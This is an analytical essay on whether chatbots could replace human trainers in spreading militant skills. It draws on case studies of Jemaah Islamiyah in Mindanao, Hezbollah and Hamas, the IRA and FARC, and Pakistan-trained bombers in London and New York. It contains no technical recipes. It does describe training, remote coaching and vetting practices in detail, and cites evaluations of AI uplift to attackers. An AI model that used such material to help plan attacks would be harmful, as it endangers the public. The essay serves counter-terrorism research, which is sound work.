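# Will conversational AI replace human trainers in the spread of militant technical expertise?

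## What a trainer passes on that a manual does not

Armed groups depend on practical skills such as making and handling weapons, studying a target, and moving and communicating without attracting the police. Most groups have learned these skills from other people. Veterans take what they know from one war to the next, allied organisations send each other instructors, and recruits travel to camps for classes taught by experienced people. A trainer is a person who teaches militants a practical skill, normally face to face. Manuals and videos have also circulated for decades, and some people have tried to learn from those alone, with no one to answer questions or watch them practise (manual-only learning).

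Unlike manuals, chatbots built on large language models answer follow-up questions. They could replace trainers, make trainers more useful, or change little.

Much of counter-terrorism relies on trainers being few and having to meet their pupils. Travel across borders and activity at camps give intelligence services a chance to detect them. Training is also an exchange. RAND (2007), an American research organisation, examined eleven groups in the Middle East, South America and Southeast Asia and found that when one group taught another, both usually gained something operational. A group with nothing to offer may therefore find no teacher. A chatbot requires no cash or safe haven in return, and nobody has to travel to use it. If it can do the trainer's job, plotters will skip many of the steps at which the police now catch them.

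Not everyone can use a chatbot. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a May 2026 article in the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy, puts internet use in 2025 at 13 per cent of the population in Chad and under 20 per cent in Mozambique, two countries with severe terrorist threats. Using a chatbot can also leave evidence or give advance warning.

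Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motive, and that the newest AI models are starting to close the capability gap. By contrast, the Combating Terrorism Center article concludes that AI speeds up terrorists' propaganda and research, but finds little evidence that it lets them do anything they could not do before. Some of this disagreement is about what "capability" means, since lacking information is a different problem from lacking practice.

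### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Written instructions can convey explicit knowledge, which a stranger can follow from the page, but they do not fully convey tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that come from practice and correction.

RAND's *Aptitude for Destruction*, a 2005 study of how terrorist groups learn, illustrates the difference with the mortars of the Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group in Northern Ireland. The group reportedly started from military reference books. Its early weapons went astray and killed civilians, and some killed the members firing them. Its engineers watched the results, made changes and tried again until whole cells had become expert. The books supplied the explicit knowledge, and the group learned the rest from its failures. RAND concludes that few activities need only one kind of knowledge, and that someone who wants the tacit kind often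 has to meet the expert in person.

The political scientist Michael Kenney applied this distinction to militants on the internet. His *Beyond the Internet* (2010) challenges the view that online material lets terrorists prepare attacks without camps or practical experience. He uses the Greek words *techne* for abstract technical knowledge and *mētis* for practical knowledge, which correspond roughly to explicit and tacit knowledge.

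Kenney argues that the internet spreads techne well, but that attacks also take mētis, which people acquire by doing a thing repeatedly in the conditions where they will have to do it. Reading therefore leaves a gap, which is wider for bomb-making than for shooting, although even for shooting, a former State Department agent told him, "you still have to go to the range". A British official said that a would-be attacker needs "someone who can help you translate the recipe into action". Militants also expose themselves when they practise. The National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), Kenney's short version for police, presents this as a dilemma in which those who practise risk surveillance, and those who do not practise make mistakes that an alert officer can spot.

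Kenney makes a good case that practice is necessary, but he does not show that a trainer is. In RAND's account, the Provisional IRA's engineers had plenty of practice and no visiting instructor. A trainer makes practice faster and safer, because someone who has seen a mistake before can catch it early. We can't tell from Kenney's argument whether chatbots can shorten practice in the same way, since he was writing about documents, videos and chat rooms.

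He prefers the Greek words because, in his view, the usual distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge misses improvisation, cunning and local knowledge. That distinction depends on whether someone can write a thing down and pass it on. His example is two of the September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, who had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia. Al-Qaeda first meant them to be pilots, but they struggled to learn English and needed help to rent an apartment in California, and men who had lived in Germany for years took over the role. A trainer therefore cannot pass on everything an attacker needs. Some of it comes from having lived in a place, and plotters who grew up in the country they attack already have it.

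The fullest account is Kenney (2008), *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*, which draws on court records, press reports and five months of fieldwork in 2007. Kenney interviewed 57 people in Britain and 31 in Spain. Six of the British interviewees were active or former militants, but the people he quotes on the limits of online learning are police and intelligence officials, a think-tank analyst and an explosives expert, who spent most of a day going through online manuals with him and dismissed most of their contents as rubbish. Three well-connected contacts introduced Kenney to many of his other interviewees. He warns that his findings cannot reliably extend beyond the people he spoke to, and that his sample of manuals was too small to be conclusive.

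Kenney accepts two apparent counterexamples, the bombers of Casablanca in 2003 and Cairo in 2005, who reportedly worked from downloaded instructions. He says the impact of such devices appears limited, which is hard to reconcile with his own figure of forty-five dead in Casablanca. He argues more convincingly that it is unclear from published accounts whether these men had practised first. He also says that only a small number of terrorists have succeeded this way.

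Kenney complains that much online material is wrong and a novice cannot tell which parts, and also that reading gives no practice. Chatbots plausibly ease the first problem because a confused reader can now ask questions, but they do not remove it, since they also produce false answers that sound confident and a novice is badly placed to notice. They leave the lack of practice largely unchanged.

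### Six things a trainer does

"Training" covers several jobs, and separating them makes it easier to say what a chatbot might replace. A trainer explains the subject, demonstrates the task, watches the learner try it, corrects mistakes, and answers questions as they come up. Often he also supplies materials and contacts. He decides whom to teach, turning away people who seem unreliable, and holds the rest to the group's rules.

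The table compares a book or video, a distant human and a chatbot on each job. The distant human is an operative who guides a plotter one-to-one through messaging apps. This practice is here called remote coaching, but it is also known as virtual planning or cybercoaching. The entries cover what is possible in principle, leaving aside the safeguards AI developers use to make their systems refuse harmful requests.

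| What the trainer does | Book or video | Distant human | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstrates | Yes on video, the same for every viewer | Yes, by video | Partly, in words and images |
| Watches and corrects | No | Partly, from what the learner sends | Partly, from what the learner describes or shows |
| Answers questions as they arise | No | Yes, when both are online | Yes, at any hour |
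| Supplies materials and contacts | No | Yes, if he has a network | No |
| Vets and disciplines | No | Partly | No |

The row on watching and correcting is the most debatable. A trainer in the room sees things the learner wouldn't think to mention, while a distant coach or a chatbot depends on the learner's own report, which tends to omit whatever a beginner has failed to notice. Pictures and video narrow the gap, but an experienced human also knows what to ask to see, and how well a chatbot can match that is an empirical question. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from a Washington think tank, argues that AI can organise and personalise information, help users work through a problem in repeated attempts and even act as a sort of mentor, but does not replace experience or organisation.

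People get materials and contacts through others who trust them, and a chatbot has no acquaintances to introduce them to. The Madrid train bombers of 2004 got their explosives because one of their leaders, Jamal Ahmidan, was a drug trafficker who could trade hashish for them with other criminals. A Spanish police inspector told Kenney that people who do not know someone able to teach them find it much harder to become involved.

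A trainer's vetting of volunteers greatly helps an organisation that fears informers, but a plotter working alone loses nothing without it. CSIS worries that a conversational system could validate an isolated person's grievances and keep him committed. The system would then be doing part of a recruiter's work without vetting anyone.

Real trainers often fall well short of doing all six jobs. The Pakistani camps Kenney describes could be a tent or two, or a walled house, with one trainer, an assistant and ten to twenty students. Mohammed Junaid Babar, who took part in a 2004 plot to bomb targets around London and later testified against the others, recalled that trainees fired only a couple of shots each, on the last day, for fear of the neighbours. A chatbot should be compared with this kind of teaching, not with an ideal instructor who has unlimited time.

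### Uplift, substitutes and complements

Uplift is the difference a tool makes to what someone achieves, compared with the best they could do without it. A former London police official used furniture assembly to explain the value of practice to Kenney, and the same example can illustrate uplift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred novices try to build a wardrobe. Ten would finish with no help, 35 with a search engine, 40 with the printed instructions, 50 with a chatbot and 80 with a carpenter beside them. The chatbot's uplift is 40 people compared with no help, 15 compared with the search engine, 10 compared with the instructions and minus 30 compared with the carpenter. All four figures are correct, but quoting the first without its baseline makes the chatbot look four times as important as it is to someone who already has the instructions.

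Published claims about uplift from AI often lack a comparison with what people can do without it. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, a July 2026 press release from an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, reports that around a third of responses from 27 leading models gave a would-be attacker "usable uplift". That figure rates the answers, but measuring uplift would also require comparing people who try to act on them with people who try without them. The question in the Combating Terrorism Center article is what terrorists can do with generative AI that they could not do before, when they already had search engines and manuals.

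A chatbot is a substitute for a trainer if it reduces the need for one, and a complement if it makes a trainer's work more productive. In the wardrobe example the chatbot is a poor substitute for the carpenter, but it could still be a good complement if novices arrived knowing the basics and the carpenter could teach twice as many. The same chatbot can be both, since a group might need fewer days of teaching per recruit and get more out of each day. Arresting a trainer achieves less than it used to if chatbots are substitutes, but more if they are complements, because each trainer then reaches more people.

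The question also depends on whether one looks at a single answer from a chatbot or a single plotter. For an answer, the question is whether it is correct and better than what a search would have found. For a plotter, the question is whether he gets further with a chatbot through all the stages where stress, lack of money or clumsiness can stop him. Plotters working alone often have no trainer, so they start from a low baseline and a chatbot may have more room to help them.

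RAND treats a group's learning as four processes: acquiring, interpreting, distributing and storing knowledge. Young groups keep most of what they know in their members' heads, and lose it when those members die or leave. A chatbot could make the explicit part of that knowledge easier to recover, but it would help less with the tacit part. An organisation that already has veterans and a safe place to practise may gain little from better answers. So a model that scores well on single questions may change little for a plotter, and helping individual plotters does not necessarily strengthen an organisation. CSIS expects roughly this pattern, with a modest rise in competence among lower-level actors and no surge in sophisticated attacks.

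### What the cases leave out

Nearly everything known about how militants learn comes from arrests, trials and defectors. In *Modelling Terrorist Technology Transfer*, Earnhardt and Ackerman describe the movement of technology to terrorists as relatively understudied. RAND found that information on how groups learned was not always easy to find, even for groups that analysts had followed for many years.

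The gaps in the evidence are not random. Suppose a hundred people try to learn from a manual. Ninety give up unnoticed, the police arrest five, and five carry out an attack. A researcher working from court files and news reports sees ten cases, half of them successful, when the true success rate is one in twenty. Abandoned attempts therefore make learning from a manual look more effective than it is. Successes missing from the record have the opposite effect. In a war zone there is seldom a trial to establish how a bomb-maker learned his trade, and suicide attackers die before anyone can question them.

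The channels also differ in the evidence they leave. Camps produce witnesses, such as Babar. A manual on a seized computer proves that someone had it, but Kenney complains that many writers treat this as proof that he could use it. Conversations with a chatbot may survive word for word and end up in an indictment, while a conversation with an instructor comes to light only if someone who was there talks. A count of cases by channel therefore partly reflects how much evidence each channel leaves for the police to find.

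## Armed groups teaching one another: Mindanao, the Palestinian territories and Colombia

Armed groups without an expert have often borrowed one from another group. The widest comparison of such arrangements is RAND's *Sharing the Dragon's Teeth* (2007), by Kim Cragin, Peter Chalk, Sara Daly and Brian Jackson, which found that both sides usually gain. It covers eleven groups from Mindanao in the southern Philippines, the West Bank and Gaza Strip, and south-west Colombia. For each place, it examines why groups shared skills and weapons, what they exchanged, and what helped or hindered them. It treats seeking a new technology and absorbing it as separate problems, since a group can be taught a skill and still be unable to use it.

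RAND found that when groups decided whether to share, they gave more weight to what they might gain or lose in operational capability than to ideological agreement. Because exchanges took place in all three regions, the comparison can show what those exchanges had in common, but not how far similar groups got without a teacher.

### Jemaah Islamiyah and the Moro groups

The best evidence comes from Mindanao. The Moros, the Muslim minority of the southern Philippines, have had separatist armies since the early 1970s, and by the 1990s the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) was one of the main ones. Its teachers came from Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian-led network that later carried out the 2002 Bali bombings. International Crisis Group's *Southern Philippines Backgrounder* (2004) reconstructs the training from interviews with MILF members and men who attended a training camp, and from police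 interrogations that its researchers cross-checked in interviews.

The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) and Jemaah Islamiyah met abroad. In the 1980s Filipino and Indonesian volunteers trained together at a camp that the Afghan commander Abdul Rasul Sayyaf ran in Pakistan, near the Afghan border. About four Moros joined a class of some sixty Indonesians that started in 1986, and two of the four went on to teach later arrivals. One of their pupils was Nasir Abbas, whom Jemaah Islamiyah sent to Mindanao in 1994 to teach Moros. Salamat Hashim, who founded the MILF, was also friends with Jemaah Islamiyah's military chief, whom he had met in Pakistan around 1984.

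By 1994 Jemaah Islamiyah could no longer easily train people in Afghanistan, and Mindanao was closer and cheaper. That October it sent five men to Camp Abu Bakar, the MILF's main base, where their hosts had prepared nothing. Three of the five left after a month. Abbas found a secluded site on the base and named it Camp Hudaibiyah. The first sixty trainees, all from the MILF, cleared the land with machetes during their two-month stay, and another group followed them.

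The instructors stayed much longer than their pupils. Abbas taught for about two years and his colleague Qotadah, an explosives expert, for nearly three. Their successors each taught for roughly half a year. A former trainee told The Manila Times (2017) that his Indonesian instructors spoke a mixture of Tagalog, Maranao, Maguindanao, English and Arabic, so they could teach local men without an interpreter.

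In 1998 the camp added an eighteen-month officer course. By then the arrangement had come to benefit Jemaah Islamiyah more than its MILF hosts, and the seventeen cadets were all Jemaah Islamiyah members. Live practice was scarce, as it was in the Pakistani camps. Students got three rounds for each weapon, and a visitor in 1998 saw twenty trainees sharing twelve rifles. But between terms the MILF gave the cadets experience they couldn't get in a classroom, taking them to a position facing government troops, where each group spent a week on guard duty and patrols. Nine of the seventeen then stayed on to teach the next class of fifteen, three of whom died in training accidents.

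After the Philippine army captured Camp Abu Bakar in July 2000, Jemaah Islamiyah moved its trainers to a camp further into the mountains. Five bombs in Manila killed 22 people on 30 December 2000. Fathur Rahman al-Ghozi, an Indonesian who had taught at Hudaibiyah, organised the bombings with Mukhlis Yunos of the MILF. Zulkifli, a Javanese graduate of the officer course, planned the bombing of a General Santos City department store that killed 15 people in April 2002. International Crisis Group believes he was also the chief planner of the 2003 bombings of Davao's airport and ferry wharf, which killed 38. According to RAND, the exchanges made the Filipino groups more effective and helped to increase the number of their attacks between 2003 and 2005.

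The training may not have caused all of this, because Moros could already make bombs. MILF camps had taught bomb-making systematically since at least the late 1980s, and by the early 1990s militants were using bomb threats to extort money from bus companies and shops. Mukhlis had taught explosives inside the MILF since 1991, three years before the Indonesians came. Between 1990 and 1993 a separate academy, with military training at another MILF camp, trained three classes of about fifty, split between the MILF and the smaller, more violent Abu Sayyaf Group. A captured Abu Sayyaf member told police that Zulkifli credited his own skill to the MILF, but the Indonesians taught on the same base and the prisoner may have confused the two.

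In the Manila bombings, the foreigners from Jemaah Islamiyah seem to have contributed planning, funds and direction at least as much as technique. Mukhlis had the team and a man who could get explosives. Al-Ghozi brought the money, and according to International Crisis Group, his offer to pay for everything was all that was needed.

The MILF's motives had changed too. According to Mukhlis, his commander ordered the Manila attack in response to Salamat Hashim's call to take the struggle to enemy territory after the army's offensive. International Crisis Group lists two bombings for 2001, nine for 2002 and ten for 2003, not all of them by Jemaah Islamiyah, and says only that the rise "may reflect" a more aggressive local leadership under Zulkifli. The list starts in 2000, so these figures can't be compared with those for the years when the camp was busiest.

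Some of the testimony is shaky. Mukhlis withdrew his guilty plea and said police had tortured him. The police and military intelligence blamed different people for the Davao bombings, and more than a year later nobody had been successfully prosecuted. The account of who taught whom at Hudaibiyah is firmer because it rests on testimony from several men who were there.

### Hezbollah and the Palestinian groups

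Jemaah Islamiyah's instructors travelled to their pupils, but Hezbollah's best-known Palestinian pupils were men Israel had expelled to Lebanon. In December 1992 Israel expelled about 415 men, most of whom it accused of belonging to Hamas and some to the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lebanon refused to let them go further, so they camped on a hillside at Marj al-Zuhur in the south of the country. Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, helped them, and histories of Hamas commonly trace the group's first instruction from Hezbollah to this camp. Almost all the men were home within a year.

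There is no public list of instructors and terms like the one for Hudaibiyah. The teaching could have lasted no longer than the men's year in Lebanon. Most of them were clerics, professionals and activists, and it is unclear how many learned anything about explosives.

The dates also limit how much of Hamas's bombing the camp can explain. Hamas carried out its first suicide car bombing in April 1993, in the West Bank, while most of the deportees were still in Lebanon. Yahya Ayyash, an engineering graduate from the West Bank who built its early bombs, was not among them. The deadlier campaign inside Israel began in April 1994, after the men had returned, and lessons from Hezbollah may well have contributed to it. But it also began weeks after an Israeli settler shot dead 29 Muslim worshippers in Hebron, which Hamas gave as its reason. As in Mindanao, the group gained a new motive and new skills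 at nearly the same time.

Over the following decades the relationship grew beyond training. A 2020 analysis by the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs, an Israeli think tank, describes how Hamas and Islamic Jihad turned from guerrilla militias into armies through a long process that Iran began and Hezbollah actively assisted. Iran supplied money and sophisticated equipment along with the training. USIP's *Iran and the Palestinians in Gaza* distinguishes Hezbollah, which Iran created, from the two Palestinian groups, which already existed when Iran began sponsoring them. Hezbollah was therefore passing on the kind of help it had first received from Iran.

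Because the training came with weapons and cash, nobody can say how much the Palestinian groups would have improved from the lessons alone. The Israeli analysis calls both groups "full-fledged Iranian proxies", which is too strong for Hamas at least. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the Syrian civil war caused a rift between Iran and the Palestinian groups, after which Iran withheld funds and played factions off against one another to win the groups back. A sponsor that provides money as well as training can punish a group by stopping the money, which gives it more control than it would have over a group that only wanted knowledge.

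### The Provisional IRA and the FARC

In August 2001 Colombian police arrested three Irishmen, James Monaghan, Martin McCauley and Niall Connolly, at Bogotá airport. They were travelling on false passports and had spent about five weeks in a part of south-west Colombia from which the government had withdrawn its troops to allow peace talks with the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), the country's largest guerrilla army. Prosecutors charged them with training FARC on behalf of the Provisional IRA. The men said they had gone to see the peace process.

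A judge in Bogotá acquitted all three of the training charge in April 2004 and convicted them only of using false passports. The prosecution appealed, and that December a higher court reversed the acquittal and sentenced them to seventeen years in prison, but they had already left the country. They reappeared in August 2005 in Ireland, which had no extradition treaty with Colombia. In 2020 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a tribunal created under Colombia's 2016 peace agreement with FARC, granted them amnesty. The amnesty did not settle which court had judged the evidence of training correctly.

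Governments alleged much more than the courts considered. StrategyPage's *Terrorism* (2002) relayed a US congressional staff report on Colombian claims that FARC, the IRA, Iranians, Cubans and Basque militants were all sharing techniques. The US State Department said that at least fifteen IRA members went to Colombia between 1998 and 2001, and traced the first contact to Connolly in 1997. In a competing account, the Basque group ETA introduced the IRA to FARC. *Colombia*, a post on the Northern Irish politics blog Slugger O'Toole, reproduces the RAND pages that contain both accounts.

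RAND infers that the IRA's leaders approved the trip, because the IRA forbade its members to freelance and the three were therefore unlikely to have acted alone. Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, vehemently denied it. RAND suggests that the leaders may have wanted the arrangement because the IRA was on ceasefire and risked losing its skills, while FARC fought every week and could try out new weapons in battle. The zone was also out of sight of the British and Northern Irish security services. British intelligence speculated that FARC paid as much as $2 million. Some officials told RAND that the IRA was testing a weapon of its own in Colombia, but RAND found no public information to confirm it.

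RAND's press release omits these hedges on the main point and says that the IRA trained FARC in mortars and guerrilla tactics, among other things. It adds that the new skills helped FARC to fight better in towns in 2001. If that is right, the three men can have contributed little, since they reached the zone only weeks before their arrest in August. In that case earlier visitors must have done most of the training, but the evidence for their trips is government allegations that no court tested. FARC had also been fighting since the 1960s and had just controlled a large territory undisturbed for almost three years, which would probably have improved its fighting with or without Irish help.

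### What the exchanges needed besides knowledge

In all three regions, trainers and trainees needed a place to meet where the police would not find them, and in two of the regions the government had allowed one. Colombia withdrew its troops from the zone as a concession to FARC. The Philippine government long tolerated MILF control of Camp Abu Bakar, and in February 1999 it signed a document acknowledging that the ceasefire covered the base. RAND therefore warns that offering safe havens as an incentive to negotiate makes it easier for groups to pass on technology, and it also recommends tighter borders.

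That advice needs qualifying, because in Mindanao force alone scattered the training without stopping it. After the army took Camp Abu Bakar, many small sites replaced the large one, and a course could now consist of one Filipino teaching one Indonesian. A peace process did more. International Crisis Group's *The Philippines* (2008) says a joint committee, through which the government and the MILF shared intelligence on terrorists, made it possible for the MILF to expel key foreign militants from mainland Mindanao in 2005. Three years later, about two dozen foreigners still remained in the south, half of them in a Jemaah Islamiyah camp under MILF protection. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, attributes such protection to MILF hardliners who wanted to keep their foreign connections until there was a durable peace.

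Access to the camps depended on trust. The Indonesians got into Camp Abu Bakar because their leaders and the MILF's had known one another for a decade. The MILF did not admit Abu Sayyaf, although the two groups' men had trained together at the academy of the early 1990s. Abu Sayyaf's leader Kadaffy Janjalani, a graduate of that academy, had long wanted to send men to Hudaibiyah. Several years earlier, an al-Qaeda operative had urged Abu Sayyaf to join forces with the MILF, but Abu Sayyaf's founder refused because he thought the MILF cared more about money than jihad. One possible explanation for such refusals, from an analyst writing for the Washington Institute, is that groups help each other more readily when they share a broad cause but operate in different places, so neither has much reason to fear the other's growth. Hezbollah and Hamas fit this description, as do the IRA and FARC if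 general revolutionary sympathy counts as a shared cause.

Abu Sayyaf eventually secured training by approaching Zulkifli directly in early 2001. He agreed to take its men for courses of a few weeks or months if his own could get field experience in Abu Sayyaf's camps. At least two Indonesians went. In the other cases, the trainers received land, money or political influence. Jemaah Islamiyah also had to fund its own training. One branch raised about $10,400 from its members in 1998 to buy arms for training at Hudaibiyah, and its treasurer heard that this became a regular charge every six months. RAND suggests blocking payments between groups so that the exchange is no longer worthwhile. That might have worked on the IRA, but it would not have affected a swap of field experience for lessons.

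The time trainees could spare varied widely. Cadets on the officer course trained for eighteen months, while Jemaah Islamiyah members with jobs in Malaysia and Singapore took two-month courses. Some Singaporeans could manage only three weeks.

A chatbot could have answered Abu Sayyaf's questions without the MILF's permission, but it could not have arranged a week facing an enemy army. The MILF would have gained little from better explanations because it already had its own explosives instructors. A chatbot would probably have helped the Singaporean with three weeks' leave more. If he had used it to cover the classroom material at home, his instructors could have spent the whole visit on practice, and the chatbot would have complemented the camp.

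### Watching the people with ordinary skills

Intelligence analysts pay close attention to anyone who knows about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. RAND argues that people with conventional explosives skills deserve the same attention, because they are the ones who move between groups and teach. The three regions support this argument. None of the exchanges centered on unconventional weapons, and in Mindanao a handful of instructors trained a class of seventeen, more than half of whom became instructors themselves. Arresting one of the original instructors early would have prevented more than arresting one of his pupils. Foreign instructors have since reached other wars, including the one in north-east Nigeria.

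Judging which of these men matter is difficult. Zulkifli bin Hir, a Malaysian known as Marwan (not the Javanese Zulkifli), hid in the southern Philippines for more than a decade. In 2005 he and other foreigners trained members of Abu Sayyaf, according to the Inquirer's *Int’l terrorist Marwan a US-trained engineer*. The United States offered $5 million for him. Rappler's *Marwan not ‘world-class terrorist,’ says report* cites unverified reports that he had trained 300 bomb-makers, along with doubts about them. *Killing Marwan in Mindanao* (2015), by the Jakarta research institute IPAC, concludes that he was dangerous but nothing like the master terrorist he was reputed to be. Philippine police thought him so important that they went after him in January 2015 without using the existing arrangements for coordinating with the MILF. They killed him, but 44 police officers and 18 MILF fighters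 also died, and the battle set back a peace agreement that had taken almost two decades to negotiate.

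## Bombers trained in camps who then worked alone

Pupils in Mindanao stayed close to their teachers, and some fought or taught beside them for years. A recruit who trains abroad to attack a Western city has to go home first. He then works in a rented flat or a garage, months after his last lesson, with nobody to check what he does. Four plots by men who trained in Pakistan give some idea of how much such recruits retain. Only the first, the suicide bombings of London's transport system on 7 July 2005, killed anyone. A separate cell tried to do the same a fortnight later. Najibullah Zazi, an Afghan immigrant to the United States, planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009, and Faisal Shahzad, a Pakistani-born American, left a car bomb in Times Square in 2010.

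### Two London cells with the same handler

Hoffman (2009), in *Radicalization and Subversion*, recalls that officials, pundits and journalists at first dismissed the 7 July bombers as untrained amateurs with no links to al-Qaeda. Ten months after the attack, the government's account, the House of Commons' *Report of the Official Account of the Bombings in London* (2006), still called the extent of al-Qaeda's involvement unclear. It said the bombers could have found the expertise in open sources, but that advice from someone with experience was more likely. In 2005, a researcher classifying attacks by how the bombers learned could easily have counted this one as a success for learning from manuals alone.

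Their leader, Mohammed Siddique Khan, had been going to camps for years. James Brandon, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center, traces his training to July 2001, when he attended camps run by a Kashmiri militant group. Khan returned for two weeks in July 2003 and learned to use light weapons. His last trip, with fellow bomber Shehzad Tanweer, lasted from 19 November 2004 to 8 February 2005.

Most of what is known about that trip comes from a report that European and American security services believe Rashid Rauf wrote for al-Qaeda. Rauf was a Birmingham man who had fled to Pakistan and become a fixer for British recruits. The Combating Terrorism Center's *A Biography of Rashid Rauf* summarises his account. Rauf waited a couple of weeks before contacting Khan and Tanweer, judged that they were committed, and took them to a senior commander in the tribal areas, who persuaded them within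 days to attack Britain. Rauf escorted them to explosives training only after they had agreed, so the lessons filled a fraction of their eleven-week stay. He also planned to travel back with them and help, but could not get a passport in time.

Rauf instead coached them from Pakistan by e-mail, online messages and phone calls, helping them choose targets and solve technical problems as they arose. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, evidence at the inquest included a series of calls from Rawalpindi to Khan, mostly in May and June 2005. One lasted six minutes and came five days before the attack. A detective told the inquest he thought the calls had to be guidance on making and detonating the bombs. The attack killed 52 people, five months after Khan and Tanweer flew home. The other two bombers, Hasib Hussain and Jermaine Lindsay, are not known to have attended any camp abroad, so two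 trained men were enough for a cell of four.

Muktar Said Ibrahim, who led the 21 July cell, was in Pakistan the same winter. The judge at his trial accepted that he had gone there in December 2004 to learn bomb-making, according to a press report in *In the Media*, a digest from the LCCSA, an association of London solicitors. Ibrahim arrived with two other Britons. Rauf again assessed the newcomers and passed them to the same commander for training, but spent less time with them. Both of Ibrahim's companions died in an accident during the explosives course. Ibrahim's visa was about to expire, so he and Rauf met only briefly in Islamabad to arrange his flight, record his suicide video and agree how they would communicate.

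Ibrahim sent a note saying he had arrived safely, then stopped answering. Rauf reached him through other people, but learned only that the operation was going ahead. On 21 July, more than four months after Ibrahim's return, four men tried and failed to set off their bombs. A Court of Appeal judgment held by the National Archives records that a jury convicted them of conspiracy to murder in July 2007 and that each received a life sentence with a minimum of 40 years. The men had told the jury that their bombs were a hoax.

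Rauf thought that contact explained the difference, because he could help Khan through technical difficulties and could not help Ibrahim. The two cells make an unusually good comparison because they had the same handler, commander and season of training. But Rauf was reporting to his superiors on his own work, after the event, and had a motive to believe that his help mattered. The two leaders also differed before they left Pakistan. Khan had been to camps twice before and had a trained partner beside him at home. Ibrahim had few contacts in Pakistan and no previous camp experience there, and the two men who trained with him were dead. By Rauf's account, Ibrahim also got less attention from his instructors. Any of these differences could explain why one cell's bomb worked and the other's failed, with or without the phone calls.

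### Zazi's messages and Shahzad's five days

Zazi flew to Pakistan in August 2008 with two friends from New York, Zarein Ahmedzay and Adis Medunjanin, to join the fighting in Afghanistan. According to the Justice Department, an al-Qaeda facilitator in Peshawar sent them to Waziristan, where two leaders told them they would be more useful attacking New York. One was Rauf, who had escaped from Pakistani custody. The three friends learned to use several kinds of weapons, and Zazi stayed for further instruction in explosives. He returned to the United States in January 2009 and moved to Colorado.

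Zazi had prepared in case he forgot his training. American prosecutors found that he had e-mailed himself pages of handwritten notes from his course while he was still in Pakistan. When he started work in earnest in the late summer, the notes were not enough. In early September, about eight months after his return, he sent a contact in Pakistan several increasingly urgent messages asking for help with the explosives.

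The contact was a courier known as Ahmad. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's biography of Rauf, Ahmad met recruits, took them around and later managed the e-mail account through which they could reach al-Qaeda's leaders. He was also in touch with a cell in Oslo and one in northern England that British authorities had uncovered in April 2009. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American government watchdog, reported in 2014 that the National Security Agency was already monitoring the courier's address when it read a message from someone unknown in the United States urgently seeking advice on making explosives. The agency told the FBI, which identified Zazi.

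Zazi still drove to New York, arriving with explosives on 10 September 2009, according to the Justice Department's *Najibullah Zazi Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Use Explosives*. Serrano's *Guilty plea in New York terrorism case* reports that he came to fear police were following him and left the city. The FBI arrested him in Colorado on 19 September. It is not known whether the bombs would have worked. Zazi and Ahmedzay pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Medunjanin in 2012.

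Shahzad had much less instruction than Khan or Zazi. At his plea hearing in June 2010 he told the judge he had spent about six weeks with the Pakistani Taliban in Waziristan, starting in December 2009, and that the bomb-making course had lasted five days. He returned to Connecticut in early February 2010. The group sent him about $12,000, and prosecutors said he kept in touch with it over the internet while he prepared. On 1 May he parked his vehicle in Times Square with the bomb inside and walked away. The bomb did not explode. Street vendors noticed smoke and alerted the police, who traced Shahzad through the vehicle and arrested him two days later on a plane bound for Dubai. He is serving life in prison.

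### Did the skill fade?

Zazi is the clearest case of a trained man who could no longer do alone what his instructors had taught him. A parallel is the earlier British plot that police and MI5, the domestic security service, broke up in March 2004 in Operation Crevice. Its leader, Omar Khyam, first attended camps in 1999 and learned to make bombs in Pakistan in 2003. According to press accounts that Brandon cites, he contacted an al-Qaeda commander's deputy again in February 2004 to double-check his instructions.

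Research on ordinary jobs suggests why this might happen. A 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that skills declined more the longer people went without practice. Skill declined more on tasks that depended on thinking and accuracy than on physical tasks that depended on speed. Careful technical work is probably closer to the first kind of task, and handling a rifle to the second.

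Still, Zazi may not have forgotten anything when he asked for help. No one tested him at the end of his course, so he may never have learned the task properly. He may also have learned it well in a camp, with materials his instructors supplied, and then found that conditions in Colorado were different. That would fit Kenney's point that people acquire practical knowledge in the conditions where they will use it. Someone who has forgotten a step may need only a reminder from good notes or a short message, but someone who never had the skill needs to practise under supervision. Zazi had notes and still needed to ask, which counts somewhat against forgetting, although the notes may have been poor.

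It is harder to tell why Ibrahim did not ask for help, although he had an agreed way to do so. He may have feared detection or thought the work was going well. If he had made a mistake without noticing, he would not have known to ask about it.

### Short courses, weak recruits and police luck

Three of these four plots failed or were stopped, so camp training was not enough. The table compares the plots to test whether lost skill and lost contact best explain the failures.

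| Plot | Leader's training in Pakistan | Time from return to attempt | Later contact with instructors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 7 July 2005 | Camps in 2001 and 2003, then part of an eleven-week stay | 5 months | Frequent | 52 people killed |
| London, 21 July 2005 | Part of a stay of about three months | Over 4 months | Almost none | Bombs failed, nobody killed |
| New York subway, 2009 | Part of a stay of under five months | 8 months | Urgent questions in the last days | Zazi abandoned the plot, and the FBI arrested him |
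| Times Square, 2010 | Five days on explosives in about six weeks | Under 3 months | Some, over the internet | Bomb failed, nobody hurt |

The gap between training and attack explains little by itself, because Shahzad had the shortest gap and failed, whereas Khan succeeded after a longer one. The amount of training fits the outcomes better, since Khan had the most and Shahzad probably the least. A five-day course may not have taught Shahzad to build a working bomb in the first place. He may therefore have had little skill to lose, which makes his case weak evidence about whether skills fade. It also shows that contact with instructors does not make up for training that was too short, at least if he did contact them.

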